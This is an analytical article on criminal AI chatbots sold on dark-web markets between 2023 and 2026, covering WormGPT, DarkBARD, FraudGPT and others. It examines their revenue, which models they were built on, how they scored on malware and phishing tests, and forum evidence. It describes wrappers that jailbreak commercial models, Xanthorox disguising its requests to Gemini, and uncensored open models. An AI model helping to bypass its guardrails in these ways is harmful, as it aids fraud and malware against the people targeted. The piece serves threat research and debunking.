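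The seller's reputation gives this view some support. Outpost24 found that people in the underground appreciated CanadianKingpin12's services, and a vendor with years of good reviews risks that reputation by selling nothing. Market escrow would also have made a pure scam harder on Abacus than on Telegram. Lin and colleagues found no scam reports on any of the listing pages. But only ten of the 25 listings had any feedback, so the DarkBERT page may have had no complaints because nobody had bought anything there.

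The evidence of profit is weaker. Outpost24 lists the seller's prices but reports no payments for DarkBARD or DarkBERT, and its example of someone wanting to buy a whole project concerns WormGPT. Its analysts also cite forum posts suggesting that some customers had bought yearly or lifetime licences, and say that none of the tools worked for more than a month and a half. WormGPT was on sale for about that long, from 28 June to 9 August, but CanadianKingpin12's first adverts were up for only twelve days before the deletions started. Even high profits wouldn't show that the bots worked, because a seller who delivers nothing has no running costs.

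The disagreement has continued. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) treats FraudGPT as a product that fraudsters still buy and use, now as a wrapper around jailbroken commercial models. Rapid7 shows a picture of FraudGPT's website but doesn't describe logging in, which is where the Talos researchers got stuck.

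## How the episode compares with other criminal chatbots, then and since

Some of the criminal chatbots that competed with DarkBARD and DarkBERT in 2023 did work, and researchers identified the models several of them used. Most were wrappers around existing models, and a few were fairly good at writing phishing emails. WormGPT was the best-known competitor and the most likely to have run on its own model.

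### WormGPT

The Talos researchers never got past FraudGPT's login page, but SlashNext's researchers had used WormGPT. Outpost24 reported that a careless customer then published the address of WormGPT's API on 21 July 2023. The API required no password, so anyone with the address could chat with the bot for free. No such leak is on record for DarkBARD or DarkBERT.

WormGPT's seller, who used the name Last, said the bot ran on GPT-J 6B, a fairly small language model that anyone can download. Unlike S2W's DarkBERT, GPT-J predicts the next word, so it can write replies. SecurityWeek reported that, as of May 2024, WormGPT was still the only criminal LLM the Trend Micro researchers had found.

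The evidence that WormGPT ran on GPT-J is mostly the word of its seller, Last. Lin and colleagues, who had no sample to examine, left WormGPT's workings blank in their list of services. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) quotes a user of the dark-web forum Dread who remembered WormGPT as only passing questions to ChatGPT with a jailbreak. Last was probably telling the truth, because a seller asking €5,000 for a private installation has little reason to name a free model that customers could download themselves.

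WormGPT closed soon after the press found the people behind it. On 8 August Krebs on Security (2023), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, published an interview with a Portuguese programmer who said that roughly 200 customers had paid for WormGPT and that other coders had done most of the work. Last announced the closure the next day and blamed the publicity. Sophos found that the developers had already begun to restrict some subjects, including business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. SlashNext had made WormGPT famous by using it to write such an email, so by August the chatbot might have refused the same request.

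Lin and colleagues traced payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used and put its revenue at $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. This figure is almost certainly too high. The addresses received 0.24 bitcoin and 2.41 ether. The researchers valued the bitcoin at $26,783, but it was worth around $7,000, since one bitcoin traded at about $25,000 to $30,000 in those weeks. They valued the ether at $1,542, which is too low. Both values are close to the price of a single coin in mid-October 2023, when the researchers finished collecting listings, so they may have added the prices of one bitcoin and one ether by mistake. The coins received were probably worth $10,000 to $12,000 in total. They arrived in 84 payments, well short of the 200 customers that the programmer claimed, although WormGPT may have used other addresses.

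Some of the money also arrived after the project closed. The website that took Lin and colleagues' payment and delivered nothing was still open in June 2024, ten months after the project ended. Last wrote on 21 July 2023 that the group had no website and that anyone else offering WormGPT was a reseller or a scammer. But a person called darkstux was promoting the bot through a website at the time, and Outpost24 thinks darkstux was probably the developer, who may have bought the project from Last. The researchers may therefore have paid a former partner in the project or someone with no connection to it.

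### What the working wrappers could do

Lin and colleagues established that four other products relied on OpenAI models. They read the source code of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT and monitored the network traffic of BadGPT's website. XXXGPT had a demonstration copy on Poe, a platform for hosting chatbots, where its page listed the model.

The researchers then gave each service a set of requests taken from sellers' adverts, three times each, and measured how often it returned something usable. The percentages below are shares of the responses to each type of request. An email counted as readable if it had the right format and a general audience could follow it.

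| Product | Price | OpenAI model | Malicious code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | Phishing pages that worked in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

Price was a poor guide to quality. Evil-GPT cost $10 and did far better at code and emails than the two monthly subscriptions. In a review quoted by Sophos, a forum moderator thought Evil-GPT was no good for complex malware but might be worth the money to play around with. Sophos also reports that a forum user tested XXXGPT's demo and found it still refused requests, which fits its poor scores.

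The underlying models explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues class the two Davinci models as uncensored, meaning they would write almost anything, so the sellers of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT hardly needed a jailbreak. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests, so a wrapper around it worked only as well as its jailbreak. A jailbreak could work well, since EscapeGPT, which also seems to have used GPT-3.5, produced code that compiled 67% of the time.

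Because code that compiles isn't necessarily dangerous, two security professionals examined 30 of the programs that had compiled and escaped detection by antivirus tools, half from paid services and half from free chatbots. They judged 26 to be malicious. Lin and colleagues also set the services a harder task, asking for programs that would exploit two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software. Of the resulting programs, 22 compiled but none worked. About a third only printed a description of the flaw, and another third downloaded the web page about it. CanadianKingpin12 had promised that DarkBERT would help with even unpublished flaws.

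The chatbots' phishing emails were readable but not especially convincing. Lin and colleagues showed 83 people genuine emails, phishing emails from before GPT-3.5 and phishing emails written by criminal chatbots. The participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older ones. They also mistook nearly two in five genuine emails for phishing. The participants were looking out for fraud and couldn't see sender addresses or links, so the result might be different in a busy office, but the study is a better test of persuasiveness than SlashNext's judgement of a single email.

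According to SecurityWeek, Trend Micro researchers listed DarkBARD and DarkBERT as potential scams, along with XXXGPT, WolfGPT and Evil-GPT. Lin and colleagues obtained working copies of the other three, so the list is weak evidence that DarkBARD and DarkBERT didn't exist. If the advertised DarkBERT was a wrapper, it could have been as capable as WolfGPT or as useless as XXXGPT.

DarkBERT probably wouldn't have lasted, though. OpenAI retired both Davinci models on 4 January 2024, and Evil-GPT and WolfGPT stopped working, along with the DarkGPT that Lin and colleagues had bought. If DarkBERT had used the same models, a customer who paid $1,250 for lifetime access in late July 2023 would have lost it after about five months.

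### Criminal forums in 2025 and 2026

Criminals on forums now talk much more about mainstream chatbots than about criminal ones. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched about 373,000 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities on Dread. They found 968 matches for general-purpose models and 109 for five criminal ones: WormGPT, FraudGPT, EvilGPT, DarkGPT and WolfGPT. Excluding 219 uses of "LLM" from the general-purpose count lowers the ratio from about nine to one to about seven to one. The researchers didn't search for DarkBERT or DarkBARD, so the study can't show how often people mentioned them.

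Mentioning a criminal chatbot also doesn't show that someone used it. In May 2025, the Dread user who called WormGPT a middleman was warning others to avoid scams like FraudGPT, and a keyword search would count a post like that as interest in criminal AI. All AI terms together appeared in only 0.3% of the posts and comments, mostly in the hacking community. The bank fraud and money laundering communities had eight matches in total.

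*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* covers more forums and includes a close reading of about 3,200 threads. The researchers found that people discussing "Dark AI" mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking, and hardly ever discussed using the tools. Interest had been falling since early 2024 as users turned to jailbreaking ordinary chatbots, but from late 2024 users complained that jailbreaks had become difficult to find and usually stopped working within days.

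The researchers see this as compelling evidence that guardrails, the refusals and filters that AI companies build into their models, make criminal use harder. The complaints show that jailbreaking takes time and often fails, but not how many crimes the guardrails prevented. The data also come from forums that anyone can join, which leaves out more professional groups. Some users had already switched to DeepSeek, a Chinese model that they said refused less often.

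A further sample, up to July 2026, shows many forum users taking up Anthropic's Claude, mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. The researchers also noticed a clear increase in scammers selling fake access to Claude, much as earlier scammers had done with WormGPT.

Anyone who wants a chatbot without refusals no longer needs a seller like CanadianKingpin12. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the site that also hosts S2W's DarkBERT. They started from a small labelled set and traced which models and training data other models were built on. All 84 models they checked by hand were uncensored. On underground forums, they found experienced users teaching newcomers to build their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT. Download counts are a poor guide to criminal use. The most popular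 model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model without safety training that many people use for legal work.

These models have not replaced wrappers in the market for paid services, partly because commercial models are more capable. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found no homegrown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. Their main example is Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month and supposedly runs on local computers. When they examined it, the evidence pointed to a mainstream model, probably Google's Gemini, with requests disguised before they reached it. If they are right, someone was successfully selling a Google chatbot without the refusals in 2025, which is roughly what DarkBARD had promised two years earlier.

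Rapid7 likewise describes most criminal AI products as wrappers or adapted open models. It warns that names such as WolfGPT and BadGPT often belong to short-lived rebrands or scams, but accepts that some services are uncensored. Rapid7 considers the trade in stolen accounts for legitimate AI services more important than many people realise. A stolen account gives a criminal the original model at somebody else's expense, which sellers of wrappers can't easily match.

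### Attacks that used mainstream models

AI can be useful to attackers, despite the lack of success stories on forums. Ciancaglini and Sancho summarise a 2025 disclosure by Anthropic about a group with suspected ties to China that used Claude to gather information on its targets, write phishing messages and develop malicious scripts. The targets included government bodies and critical infrastructure. Dupont and colleagues add that Claude's false answers made the attackers less effective. In November 2025, Google reported finding malware, which it named PROMPTFLUX, that queried Gemini for ways to disguise its own code. The malware appeared to be unfinished, with some features still switched off.

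These cases were reported by companies that can see how people use their models, so they are much better evidence than a seller's video. But Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that a state-backed espionage group has far more money and patience than an ordinary criminal, so its success with Claude is weak evidence of what a typical FraudGPT customer could do. In both cases, the attackers used mainstream models directly rather than criminal chatbots.

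The same cases are a reason not to rely too heavily on the poor test results from 2023, because a wrapper improves whenever the model behind it does. WolfGPT ran on a model that OpenAI has since retired, while Xanthorox seems to have run on some version of Gemini. According to Sophos' *AI in the underground*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was holding back its Claude Mythos Preview model because it could find and combine software flaws about as well as highly skilled researchers. A wrapper that bypassed such a model's guardrails could do most of what CanadianKingpin12 promised in 2023. Some of the forum users Sophos observed doubted Anthropic's claims, while others speculated about how to use such a model.

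### DarkBARD's afterlife in security marketing

In 2025, Barracuda still described DarkBARD as "a significant player" in cybercrime. In the first seven months of that year, Dupont and colleagues found 50 forum threads that discussed criminal AI products. WormGPT came up in 13 of them. DarkBARD was one of 21 products with only one or two mentions, and DarkBERT was not on the list.

Barracuda's article raises the necessary doubts only near the end, where it concedes that DarkBARD may not have delivered what the seller promised, that nobody has confirmed its use in any attack and that the seller's disappearance might have been an exit scam. Before that, it suggests that the bot could help to forge identity documents. The article also infers some of what the adverts probably emphasised. It argues that DarkBARD still matters as a symbol of where cybercrime is heading, a claim that would hold even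 if the product had never existed.

Dupont and colleagues criticise this kind of writing in general, though they don't mention Barracuda. They describe the security industry's well-documented habit of marketing through "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", which scares customers into buying products they may not need. Their example is a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claiming that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI, which security professionals quickly debunked. The criticism fits the coverage of DarkBARD and DarkBERT, since SlashNext and Barracuda both sell protection against the phishing emails such bots would write.

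But security companies, including Trend Micro, Sophos and Cisco Talos, also did much of the debunking. Even Dupont and colleagues used data from Flare, which sells intelligence about cybercrime and employs one of them. A company's commercial interest is a reason to check its evidence, but it doesn't reliably predict what the company will conclude. Sometimes the same document contains both the alarm and the correction. In their latest report, Ciancaglini and Sancho say that criminal AI has moved "from experimentation to industrialization", then explain that the sellers' basic method has hardly changed.

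Criminals see the publicity too. In January 2025, a user of the Russian-language forum XSS had seen news everywhere about a chatbot called GhostGPT, but couldn't find the original and asked whether it existed. A few weeks later, another user was looking for "darkGPT" and had heard that every version on Google was a scam.
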